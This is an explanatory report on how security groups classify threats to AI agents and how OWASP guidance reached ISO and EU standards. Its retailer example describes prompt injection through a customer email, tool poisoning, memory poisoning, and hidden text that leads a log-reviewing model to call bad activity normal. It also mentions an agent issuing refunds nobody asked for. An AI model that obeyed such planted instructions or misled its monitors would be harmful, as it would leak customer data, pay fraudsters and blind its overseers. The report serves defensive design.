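The groups give much the same advice on securing AI agents, but they name, number and divide the dangers differently. No single document covers all of agent security, so a company building an agent will probably consult several and then have to work out whether two labels refer to the same danger.

A retailer might have an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a database and can issue refunds. The agent reaches the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. The agent's software requests a list of available tools from an MCP server. The server returns a name and description for each, and the software adds these to the model's input. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as an order number, the software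 sends the request to the server, which runs the tool.

A complaint about a late parcel contains hidden instructions to look up the last fifty orders, copy the buyers' names and addresses into the reply, and refund £900 to a new card.

### Finding the dangers

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a good place to start because a designer can work through it in an afternoon. The table lists the ten risks, with names taken from Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, and illustrates each one for the refund agent.

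| Risk | How it might affect the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text turns a reply about a parcel into a payment to a stranger |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses the real refund tool for an absurd amount |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reads every order because it inherited an administrator's login |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The retailer installs an MCP server that someone has tampered with |
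| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script that came in an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent stores a false refund policy and applies it to later customers |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges a message from the fraud-checking agent |
| Cascading failures | One wrong delivery status misleads the refund, stock and accounting agents in turn |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive summary gets a tired worker to approve a bad refund |
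| Rogue agents | The agent goes on issuing refunds that nobody asked for |

The hostile email could involve at least the first three. According to TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, goal hijack means that malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do, while tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts, excess privileges or poisoned input. It doesn't matter much which heading a designer chooses, and the overlap is useful because each heading suggests a different place to stop the attack.

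OWASP's main remedy is "least agency". Aikido, which sells security software, explains this as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It goes a step beyond limiting permissions. The refund agent needs permission to issue refunds, but it doesn't need the freedom to decide on its own that a £900 refund is justified. (OWASP's LLM list covers much of this ground in its single entry on excessive agency.)

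MAESTRO, CSA's February 2025 method for modelling threats to agents, takes longer but covers more of the system. The designer divides the system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The designer then lists the threats to each layer, looks for attacks that cross between layers, ranks them all by likelihood and impact, and chooses countermeasures.

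The search across layers is the most valuable step for the refund agent. Suppose the retailer saves every email as a support ticket. The hidden text is then in the data layer, and the agent may read it again next week when the same customer sends a harmless message. If the retailer uses another LLM to review the agent's logs, the text reaches that model too and may cause it to classify the logs as normal. A designer who only worked through the Top 10 could easily miss the second model. But seven layers make 21 pairs to check, which is a lot of work for a small retailer.

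### The database connection

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) covers the link between the agent and its tools. Ian Molloy and Sarah Novotny, two leads of the workstream that produced it, said in the announcement (OASIS Open, 2026) that the potential consequences become much more severe once AI can call tools and act on the world.

CoSAI describes "almost forty" threats in twelve categories, although the three groups it sorts them into add up to 34. Seven threats come from MCP's design, eight are known threats that take a new form in MCP, and nineteen are conventional. More than half therefore call for ordinary security measures, such as encrypting connections and checking file paths.

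One of the seven is tool poisoning. Because the model reads each tool's description, an attacker who can change a description can give the model instructions without sending an email. Another is overreliance on the LLM, in which the developer of an MCP server offers a very powerful tool, such as one that runs any database query, and assumes that the model will use it sensibly. CoSAI cites a demonstration very close to the retailer's situation. Researchers put instructions in a support ticket and got AI tools such as the coding assistant Cursor to expose private tables through an MCP server with direct access to a Supabase database. CoSAI lists this among "significant security incidents", though the researchers were demonstrating a weakness, not reporting a theft.

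CoSAI recommends giving each tool a single purpose and clear limits. The retailer could replace "run a query" with "show this customer's orders", and have the server decide which customer that is. The hidden request for the last fifty orders would then fail, because no tool could return them. The server has to enforce the limit because the attacker's text could override an instruction telling the model to look up one customer at a time.

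CoSAI suggests two ways to make sure a person approves risky actions. The retailer can lock the agent's settings so that ordinary staff can't switch off the confirmation prompt, or the MCP server can request confirmation itself. CoSAI also warns that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, so the retailer should probably require confirmation only for large or unusual refunds.

Some of the advice is out of proportion. In its section on governance, CoSAI states that organisations "must" run MCP servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor sealed off even from the machine's administrator. This protects against someone who takes over the machine, but an approved server would still carry out a bad request inside the sealed area, so a retailer with a limited budget should restrict its agents' tools first.

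### The right to pay

Many companies would let the agent log in through an account that several programs share. After a fraudulent refund, the logs would show only that the shared account had issued it. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an invoice agent change supplier records and start fraudulent payments, "all under a shared technical account".

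CoSAI recommends giving each agent an identity separate from those of staff and ordinary software accounts. The retailer would register the refund agent in its existing directory and give each running copy its own identity. Each copy would receive short-lived credentials that let it read the inbox and orders and issue limited refunds. When a support worker asks the agent to handle a case, the agent also gets a token that names both of them. The payment system can then check what each is allowed to do, and the log records who acted for whom.

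The checks have to happen at the last step as well as the first. In a CoSAI example, an invoice agent can pay a bill only if the agent and the worker have the right roles, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The retailer might similarly allow automatic refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the amount the customer spent or £50, whichever is lower. The £900 refund to a new card would break at least two of those conditions, even if the email had fooled the model.

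However, an attacker could still send a hundred complaints about genuine orders and collect £40 for each, because each refund would pass the rule. CoSAI expects monitoring to detect a sudden rise in payments so that staff can withdraw the agent's credentials. CoSAI's sample rule has no daily limit on total refunds, which would be easy to add.

In a press release that WBOC reproduced as *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research*, Molloy of IBM acknowledged the general problem that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful". CoSAI gives the example of a customer-support agent with access to customer records, a knowledge base and email. Each permission looks harmless, but the agent combines the records and reveals something that no single source would have. Checking permissions one at a time won't catch this, so the designer also has to consider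 what the agent could do with all of them together.

### Who answers for a bad refund?

The retailer's agent may depend on one company's model, another's cloud and a third's agent software. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides such a system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and aims to give every component "exactly one accountable party".

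CoSAI's main example is a prompt injection attack that makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation that limits the damage, and the application developer for checking inputs and controlling access to data. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and planning for incidents. CoSAI expects the companies to blame one another if responsibilities aren't divided in a way like this.

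The practical advice for the retailer is to settle these duties in contracts before anything goes wrong and to ask each supplier for evidence. A model provider might supply test results, and the supplier of the agent software might show that its stop button works. CoSAI leaves penalties for failure to contracts and the law. Its other examples show why these details matter to a retailer. In one, a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

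Some of the assignments are odd. If the retailer buys its agent as a finished online service, CoSAI makes the retailer accountable for user input and the developer accountable for the documents the agent retrieves. The retailer would be responsible for an email a stranger wrote, and the developer for records from the retailer's own database. The opposite seems more sensible, since the developer builds the input filters and the retailer keeps the records.

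### The advice they share

The groups use different formats but give consistent advice. They advise designers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that this does little harm. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person should approve consequential actions, and the system should keep a record of what the agent did, for whom and on what authority.

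These measures work best together, and none of them requires the model to recognise the hidden text. In the refund case, the narrow database tool prevents access to other customers' addresses, and the payment rule blocks the new card. If the attacker requests a large but otherwise plausible refund, the request goes to a support worker. If the worker wrongly approves it, the log helps the retailer trace the payment, find similar ones and change the rule.

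Companies seem to neglect logging more often than any other measure. CoSAI wants every request to be traceable from the person or agent that started it, through any MCP servers in between, to the tool that acted. It says most deployments have no equivalent of a "call stack", the record programmers use to see which part of a program called which. CoSAI gives no survey or count to support this, but it is plausible because an agent's work often passes through several companies' software, and each company keeps its own logs.

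Three of the five documents come from CoSAI, and the MCP and identity papers come from the same workstream under the same leads, so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't amount to five independent confirmations. The advice mostly extends older security practice, which is a better reason to trust it than the number of groups repeating it. Banks, for example, limited what clerks could pay out and required a second signature above a certain sum long before anyone had an AI agent.

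### Enforcing the rules while the agent runs

A designer can follow all this advice and still lose control of the agent later, when someone adds a tool or a supplier changes its software. The guides mostly help people design the agent beforehand, but the Agent Control Standard, donated to OWASP in 2026, is aimed at enforcement while the agent is running.

According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Resources Library*, companies can't rely on "black-box agents" that operate across clouds, online services, office servers and staff devices. Agents must be inspectable, traceable and instrumentable. For the refund agent, inspectable would mean the retailer can see which model, tools and permissions it has. Traceable would mean the retailer can follow each refund back to the email and the decision behind it. Instrumentable means other software can attach to the agent, watch what it does and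 intervene, which makes this the most important of the three for enforcement.

Suppose the model chooses the refund tool and fills in £900 and the new card. A control attached to the agent could check this request before the tool runs, then allow it, block it or send it to a person. The payment system might make the same check, but the attached control can also cover tools that have no good checks of their own. It may also have context that the payment system lacks. For instance, it could stop any refund in a session where the agent has just read an email with hidden text.

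A shared standard would be most useful to companies with agents from several suppliers, which could then apply one set of rules to all of them. For this to work, the suppliers would have to build the necessary connections into their products. They have some reason to hesitate, since the same connections would make it easier for customers to see an agent's faults or replace the supplier's own security tools.

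The control also becomes a weak point, because if it crashes, the agent must either carry on unchecked or stop. CoSAI addresses this in its advice on gateways, the checkpoints that requests pass through on the way to a tool. For highly capable agents, it says a failed gateway must block requests, and the company should plan a safe fallback, such as handing decisions to staff. The retailer's customers would wait longer for their money, but that's better than letting an agent make payments unsupervised.

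### Where the documents differ

The documents differ first in their names for attacks. When the hidden instructions arrive in an email, they are "prompt injection" in OWASP's LLM list and a cause of "agent goal hijack" in its agentic list. CoSAI also uses "prompt injection", but has a separate category, "resource content poisoning", for instructions in a database or document that an MCP server retrieves. If the retailer saves the email as a ticket and the agent fetches it over MCP, the same instructions become resource content poisoning. The distinction is useful because stored text can cause repeated attacks. But the two categories overlap, because CoSAI's definition of prompt injection also includes instructions embedded in resources.

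The numbering is worse, because the same short label can have unrelated meanings.

| Label | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Business and usage, in CoSAI's responsibility framework | The foundation model, in MAESTRO |
| L4 | The platform layer, in CoSAI's responsibility framework | An agent that works alone within its field, in the same framework |
| T4 | An immediate halt to an agent, in CoSAI's responsibility framework | A failure to separate data from instructions, in CoSAI's MCP paper |

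An engineer who reads "T4 event on an L4 agent" in an incident report would need to know which documents the two labels come from. Four of the six meanings in the table come from a single CoSAI document, so better coordination between organisations would not remove all of the ambiguity.

CoSAI's two scales of autonomy could cause more serious mistakes. Its identity paper and its responsibility framework, which the coalition approved about two months apart, both use levels L0 to L5 but measure different things. The identity paper's levels depend on how freely the software plans its work, and a scheduled data job is an example of L0, the lowest level. The responsibility framework's levels depend on how closely people supervise the software, and scheduled reports are an example of L4.

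Suppose the refund agent plans its own steps but needs a worker's approval for every refund. It fits L3 in the identity paper, alongside the invoice agent, and L2 in the responsibility framework. The retailer later lets small refunds through automatically and asks staff to handle only the exceptions. The agent plans no more freely than before, so it stays at L3 in the identity paper, but it moves to L4 in the responsibility framework. At that level, CoSAI expects a test of the off switch every month or after each new deployment, and the application's developer and the supplier of the agent software share accountability. A retailer that had recorded only "L3" could miss those extra duties. CSA has published a third scale, with six levels.

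Sharing accountability also conflicts with the principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The framework is similarly unclear about who is responsible for the safety of tools. Its description of roles gives the supplier of the agent software primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, with the application developer in support. A later table makes the application developer accountable for the application's safety systems, with the supplier in support. CoSAI may see these as different controls, but in a dispute over the £900, each company could cite a passage that places the main responsibility on the other.

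CoSAI and CSA also divide the industry differently, with eight roles in CoSAI's scheme and five in CSA's AI Controls Matrix. A company that sells agent software may therefore have to describe its duties twice, once for a customer that follows CoSAI and again for an auditor who follows CSA.

The two groups disagree substantively about agent identity. CoSAI recommends that companies extend their existing login and permission systems and avoid separate systems only for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that established protocols are inadequate for systems of several agents and calls for a "purpose-built approach". Its design includes new kinds of digital credentials and a naming service that helps agents find each other.

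CoSAI also thinks existing systems need substantial changes and accepts some of the same new credentials, so it disagrees with CSA less than it first appears. For the refund agent, CoSAI's approach looks better because the retailer controls the agent, the database and the payment system, and its security staff already know how to run the directory. CSA has a stronger case where agents from many companies deal with each other, such as when a customer's shopping agent asks the retailer's agent for a refund. CoSAI concedes that registering every agent in advance doesn't scale to such open settings.

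Other differences come from groups misjudging each other's work. CoSAI justified its new MCP threat model partly by saying that existing frameworks, including MAESTRO, assume that components behave predictably. But CSA created MAESTRO because it thought older methods handled the unpredictability of agents badly. MCP's particular features, such as a server's ability to notify an agent of new tools at runtime, are a better reason for a new threat model.

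### What the differences cost

Two months after CoSAI published its twelve categories, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) proposed a separate list of 38 for the same protocol. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also has a guide to building secure MCP servers. A developer connecting one database could reasonably read all three, and would find much of the same advice under different headings.

The people who write the guidance think its contradictions do harm. In SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), Rob T. Lee, the training organisation's head of research, said defenders had complained for two years that conflicting guidance was slowing them down. SANS students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect.

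That is believable, but the announcement also claims that fragmentation leads to "real incidents", and the figures beside that claim don't establish it. In a SANS survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to gaps in capability. Companies would have these skill and staffing problems even if every group used the same terms.

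The retailer is more certain to lose time, because its security team has to compare the documents, choose its own terms and explain them to suppliers who use different ones. A large bank can assign someone to do this, but a small retailer is more likely to pick one document and miss what the others add, or to give up on all of them.

### Translating between documents

The OWASP GenAI Security Project connects its lists to other frameworks with a crosswalk, like the ones CSA publishes for its controls. The crosswalk maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security, governance and compliance frameworks. A retailer that has found a risk in one of OWASP's lists can look up the matching control in a framework it already uses instead of writing a new one. A second crosswalk links the agentic Top 10 with AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, in both directions.

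Crosswalks are hard to maintain because each pair of documents needs its own table. Volunteers would need 28 tables to link eight documents directly, and a new edition of any document would affect seven of them. OpenCRE, an open-source OWASP platform that van der Veer helped create, instead links every document to one common set of topics, so eight documents need only eight sets of links. According to the SANS Institute, by April 2026 the AI Exchange had used OpenCRE to build a shared taxonomy of AI security terms, controls and concepts, and had put a beta version online.

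The shortcut has drawbacks. If OpenCRE files "prompt injection" and "agent goal hijack" under one topic, users will find both quickly but may take them for synonyms. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while goal hijack is a result that an attacker could also produce in other ways. If OpenCRE separates them, users may miss the connection. A table can show that CoSAI and CSA both have advice on agent identity, but if their advice conflicts, the retailer still has to decide whose to follow.

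Groups can also prevent conflicts by reading each other's drafts. The AI Alliance, an open-source group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, has joined OWASP and CSA on CoSAI's steering committee, and CoSAI says their participation ensures that the groups' efforts are aligned. A seat lets each group object to a confusing term before CoSAI approves a paper. Early results are modest, as the framework that CoSAI approved in May, two months after CSA announced its seat, still had different roles from CSA's. However, CoSAI did build on CSA's earlier responsibility model, and it had probably settled much of the framework before the new members arrived.

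### MOSAIC's promises and progress

The most ambitious attempt at coordination is MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), which began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting near Washington that the AI Exchange organised with SANS. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding participants: both of OWASP's flagship AI projects, CoSAI, CSA, SANS, the US standards agency NIST, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They agreed to coordinate through GitHub, remain fully independent and avoid creating more committees.

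Van der Veer, who led the meeting, said the job was to connect the existing frameworks rather than build another. The participants promised to share their plans in a standard format and to agree on definitions of basic terms, including safety, security and risk. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* also lists a map of the participating initiatives and alignment with the committee that writes international AI standards.

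MOSAIC's founders described it in slightly different ways. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) called it a coalition that would publish "clear, practical best practices", with working groups starting immediately. Eleven days earlier, van der Veer had told OWASP's global board by email that MOSAIC was a lightweight platform and "not a new identity". If MOSAIC publishes its own best practices, users will have one more document to compare.

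MOSAIC's public output so far consists mainly of plans. OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository explained the problem and invited contributions, but it had no releases in June. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* listed the shared definitions as in progress and a finished charter, due by 1 August 2026, as the first formal milestone. The three announcements on MOSAIC's news page are all about its founding, and none reports a finished charter or an agreed definition. The most useful product connected with the effort is the shared taxonomy, which the AI Exchange had already built when MOSAIC was formed.

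A few months is little time for eight organisations to reconcile their vocabularies, and van der Veer had set a low bar for success. In his worst case, MOSAIC would produce a map of a few initiatives and a list of issues to align, which he thought would still be "Great!" In the best case, it would help the groups speak with "one voice". The map alone would save newcomers some time, but the retailer still wouldn't know whose L4 to use.

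MOSAIC's independence rule makes the harder task more difficult. No member has to change its guidance, so progress depends on groups choosing to give up terms they have already put into training courses, audits and software. The groups also compete for influence. Van der Veer was in a hurry to set up the repository at OWASP before another member started an alternative, and called the moment "OWASP's window of opportunity". He had a practical reason, since two rival repositories would have defeated the purpose of coordinating, but his hurry also shows that the groups care who hosts the work.

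The Open Secure AI Alliance began three months after MOSAIC and isn't one of MOSAIC's founders. Its proposed incident-reporting scheme, SAFE, will need terms for what went wrong in each case, and the Alliance could adopt the shared taxonomy or invent another. CoSAI faces a similar choice in the second version of its MCP guidance, which it says is coming soon. CoSAI and OWASP both belong to MOSAIC and both advise people who build MCP servers, so that document will be an early test of whether the members are willing to use each other's terms.

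## How does community guidance enter international standards and EU law?

MOSAIC lets its members keep their own terms, but a formal standards committee has to agree on one text. In the EU, that text can also help a company show that it has complied with the law. OWASP's AI Exchange is a well-documented example of volunteers' guidance reaching such a committee, because OWASP's global board does much of its business on a public mailing list.

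### From a Dutch seat to a liaison

CEN and CENELEC created Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European standards for AI. Its Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity. Rob van der Veer, who started the Exchange, first took part as a representative of the Netherlands. He contributed text by the Exchange's volunteers, but OWASP had no standing of its own, so its involvement depended entirely on him.

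Van der Veer (2024) told the board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* that people involved in the European work had been asking what OWASP was, and that its role "wasn't always taken seriously as its not an official SDO" (standards development organisation).

OWASP therefore applied in January 2024 to become a liaison organisation, an outside group that a formal committee admits without giving it a national vote. The national members approved the application after six weeks. OWASP had signed the agreement by the end of May, but in early July van der Veer was still waiting for CEN-CENELEC to confirm receipt of the signature.

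Liaison status costs about $700 a year for each working group and lets OWASP read the group's documents, contribute text and attend its meetings. OWASP can also send several people, so a colleague can stand in for van der Veer or help him with the reading. He expected the committee to start treating the Exchange's material as input from an official partner rather than as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing."

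The agreement also opened the way to other European security committees, and Van der Veer listed several that might use OWASP's older projects. A volunteer group that joins after the main drafting can do little except comment, and Van der Veer thought it was probably too late to influence the standards for radio equipment or for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

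### Why the licence mattered

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so the committee needs text they have the right to sell. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission explained that contributors assign the exploitation rights in their material to CEN-CENELEC, for the benefit of those members.

The Exchange's CC0 licence imposes no conditions, so the committee could rewrite its text, merge it with other material and sell the result without crediting anyone. The share-alike condition on OWASP's GenAI guides would have been awkward for the committee because adaptations must carry the same or a compatible licence.

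The licence should also protect the Exchange, because the Exchange's original text was already free for everyone and the committee can't easily reverse that. This matters because CEN-CENELEC lets contributors keep using their own material only if this "does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work". A free website with much the same advice as a paid standard might seem to break that condition.

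A standard doesn't have to show which passages came from OWASP, so it is hard for outsiders to check how much the volunteers contributed.

### The international standard

Working Group 5 also works with the international committee behind ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to security threats against AI systems. That committee began work in 2022, the year the Exchange started, and van der Veer took part in it too. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, an email to the board, van der Veer (2025) reported that OWASP had successfully contributed the Exchange's security framework to both the international and European standards.

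ISO and IEC published the guide on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the record kept by Serbia's standards institute. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page on a security standards website, the guide covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each threat gets about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and reduce it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life.

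A page per threat is enough to introduce a manager to prompt injection, but not to help an engineer build an agent safely. IsecT also criticises the guide for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. A security standard can defensibly leave out accidents, but neglecting insiders is harder to defend because an employee with access to the training data is well placed to poison it.

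| | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| What it offers | Guidance on threats to any AI system | Requirements for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act |
| Who approves it | National members of ISO and IEC | National members of CEN and CENELEC |
| Status | Published October 2026 | Draft; public enquiry opened May 2026 |
| Legal effect in the EU | None by itself | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |

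### How a standard gains legal effect

Suppose a company sells software that uses an LLM to rank job applications. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. An applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to rank it first. Article 15 of the Act requires the company to make its system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its output by exploiting its weaknesses, but the Act doesn't specify which defences are enough.

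A harmonised standard is meant to fill in that detail. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write one, and a working group drafts it. The national standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft and the national bodies vote on it. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication.

After publication, the standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the substance of the text against the Act, and cites the standard if it passes. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The recruitment company could still choose other defences, but it would have to show that they satisfy the Act.

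The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so complying with a cybersecurity standard can't show that the ranking software treats women fairly. Authorities can challenge the presumption if they have evidence that a system falls short. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

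The Commission reviewed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and rejected it as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, mainly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. OWASP therefore can't assume that text accepted by ISO will also be acceptable in EU law.

### What the European draft requires

CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard is numbered prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Its public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes the table of contents, the introduction and many of the definitions. Under the draft, a company would first describe its system and how people use it, then identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It would choose measures against each relevant attack, test them and document the results.

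The draft's longest clause covers five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. The committee took both lists from Article 15 of the AI Act.

Prompt injection, the best-known danger in LLM security, isn't on the Act's list by name. The draft defines it and distinguishes instructions typed directly into a system from those hidden in a document, such as the CV. But it covers all the threats specific to generative AI in a single subsection of about a page, starting on page 35, while data poisoning gets more than two pages. This is a poor fit for the systems many companies are now building, even if some of the general measures also help against injection.

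Where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the draft also lets a company use an alternative and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility makes sense for prompt injection, since no known defence stops every attack, but it could also give a careless company an excuse. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, so the flexibility may cause problems at the review.

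Some of this resembles a problem described by JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben (Euronews, 2025). He said standard-setting organisations tend to focus more on a process than on a specific outcome, which can make an outcome harder to enforce. He was talking about bias, but his point also applies to security. The recruitment company could analyse its threats, document its choices, run its tests and still sell software that a clever applicant can fool.

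### The draft and the AI Act's deadlines

In February 2025, van der Veer told the OWASP board that the working group had approved a draft and sent it to the Commission and the EU countries for consultation. The Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards that month. It found problems with their structure, their scope, the level of detail in their requirements, and how they fitted together. The public enquiry on the cybersecurity draft didn't open until 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for that step.

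The enquiry has closed, at least in the countries that have published their dates. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gave 15 July as the German deadline for comments, and the Danish deadline was 30 July. CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced the result. The catalogue entry lists the draft at the enquiry stage and forecasts publication on 12 January 2027.

Other AI standards were late too, and the delays helped to change the law. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed both dates. According to its recitals, the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and systems for checking compliance, made the burden on companies heavier than expected.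 Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The recruitment company has therefore gained sixteen months, but the draft standard still has steps to complete and may not be usable by then. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is an encouraging precedent. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. If the cybersecurity standard came out on the forecast date and moved at the same speed, the Commission would cite it in mid-April 2027. The company would then have more than seven months to apply it, though another delay like the last one would use up that time.

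CEN and CENELEC have also tried to shorten the process. They announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. They can also publish an AI standard without the formal vote if it does well enough in the public enquiry. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

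The shortcut would be unfortunate for the cybersecurity draft, because the version that takes legal effect could still contain little on prompt injection. Security specialists outside the committee could first see the complete text during the enquiry, and one of them might well have pointed out this gap. CEN and CENELEC don't have to use the shortcut, however. Danish Standards reports that the quality management standard went through a formal vote, and that a computer vision standard was also going to a new vote after its enquiry.

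Newer subjects may also have to wait. The European Trade Union Confederation takes part in JTC 21, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the technical boards stopped registering new AI proposals outside the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the public enquiries on the requested standards are complete and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. If OWASP wanted a separate European standard on AI agents, it would probably have to wait until then.

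### Did the Exchange contribute 70 pages?

The Exchange is said to have contributed about 70 pages to the two standards. OWASP may have submitted that much material, but the published texts are very unlikely to contain that much of it.

The European draft could not hold 70 pages of material from the Exchange, because DIN lists it at 57 pages, including the cover and contents. The first set of definitions comes almost entirely from EU law, and the final annex matches the standard's clauses to the AI Act. Even if the Exchange had written everything from the first technical clause to the last technical annex, its contribution would be about 35 pages. To reach 70, ISO/IEC 27090 would have to contain another 35, but it has only about a page on each threat.

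Van der Veer (2024) made a stronger claim in a February 2024 presentation, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, which states that JTC 21 had adopted the Exchange's content "verbatim" for the AI Act. That may have been accurate for an early working draft, but the committee then had more than two years to change it before the public enquiry. The same slide lists CEN/CENELEC among the Exchange's "active liaisons", months before OWASP signed the liaison agreement, so van der Veer may have been using such terms loosely.

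Comparing the presentation with the European draft gives a better idea of what survived.

| In the Exchange (2024) | In the European draft (2026) | How close are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Threats grouped by when and where an attack happens: through use, during development or at runtime | Threats grouped under the AI Act's five headings | Many of the same threats, arranged differently |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | A definition of each, and a short subsection on generative AI | Same distinction, little detail |
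| Ordinary security measures adapted to models and data | Ordinary security falls outside the scope | Mostly absent |
| Measures that limit the effects of bad model behaviour | A "control" heading under each of the five problems | Similar idea, but the word comes from the Act |
| Three governance processes: AI risk management, information security management and secure software engineering | An annex on AI management, software engineering and information security management | Very close |

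The shared threats are weak evidence of borrowing, because security researchers everywhere write about data poisoning and model theft. The annex on governance is better evidence, because its three headings correspond to the Exchange's three governance processes. Applying ordinary software engineering to AI is also a favourite theme of van der Veer, who was the lead author of an earlier international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 5338.

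But the annex is a single page of recommendations, and a company can ignore it and still meet the standard. This may be because, under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Advice on running a good security programme, one of the Exchange's strengths, is hard to write as a requirement of that kind.

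The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, though the committee reworded it. The ISO/IEC draft described an attacker manipulating "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour". The Exchange similarly describes an attacker who manipulates data that the model uses to learn, in order to affect its behaviour. Both also give "causative attack" as another name, although that term comes from older academic work. Someone probably copied or adapted one of these definitions from the other, but it is harder to tell which was the source, since van der Veer worked on both.

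The Exchange seems to have influenced which threats the committee considered and how it described some of them. The AI Act had more influence on how the European draft is organised. Measuring this influence properly would require the working drafts, which CEN-CENELEC keeps confidential. OWASP could make the claim much easier to check by publishing the pages it submitted, with their dates.

### Expertise and speed

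The main argument for letting a community supply text is that its members know things the committee doesn't. Van der Veer told the board that CEN and CENELEC needed help from outside AI security experts, and that he had assembled 35. By July 2024 he was coordinating 50. He had an interest in presenting OWASP as indispensable, but the need was plausible. Few people in 2023 had secured an LLM application, and many of those who had were engineers with no reason to join a standards committee. They could contribute a paragraph through the Exchange without attending years of meetings.

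Several committees can also use the same text. A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere will find it easier to follow two standards if both describe data poisoning in nearly the same way.

It is less clear that the Exchange sped up the standards. Van der Veer had material ready by early 2024, and the working group had approved a draft by early 2025. Review, revision and procedure took the next fifteen months. Ready-made text can shorten drafting, but drafting may not have been the slow part. Nobody can check whether the committee would have been even slower without OWASP.

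### One person with several roles

Van der Veer signed his February 2025 email to the board with six affiliations: the AI Exchange, two other OWASP projects, his employer Software Improvement Group, ISO/IEC 27090 and the European working group. In his presentation a year earlier, he also listed advisory work for the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre.

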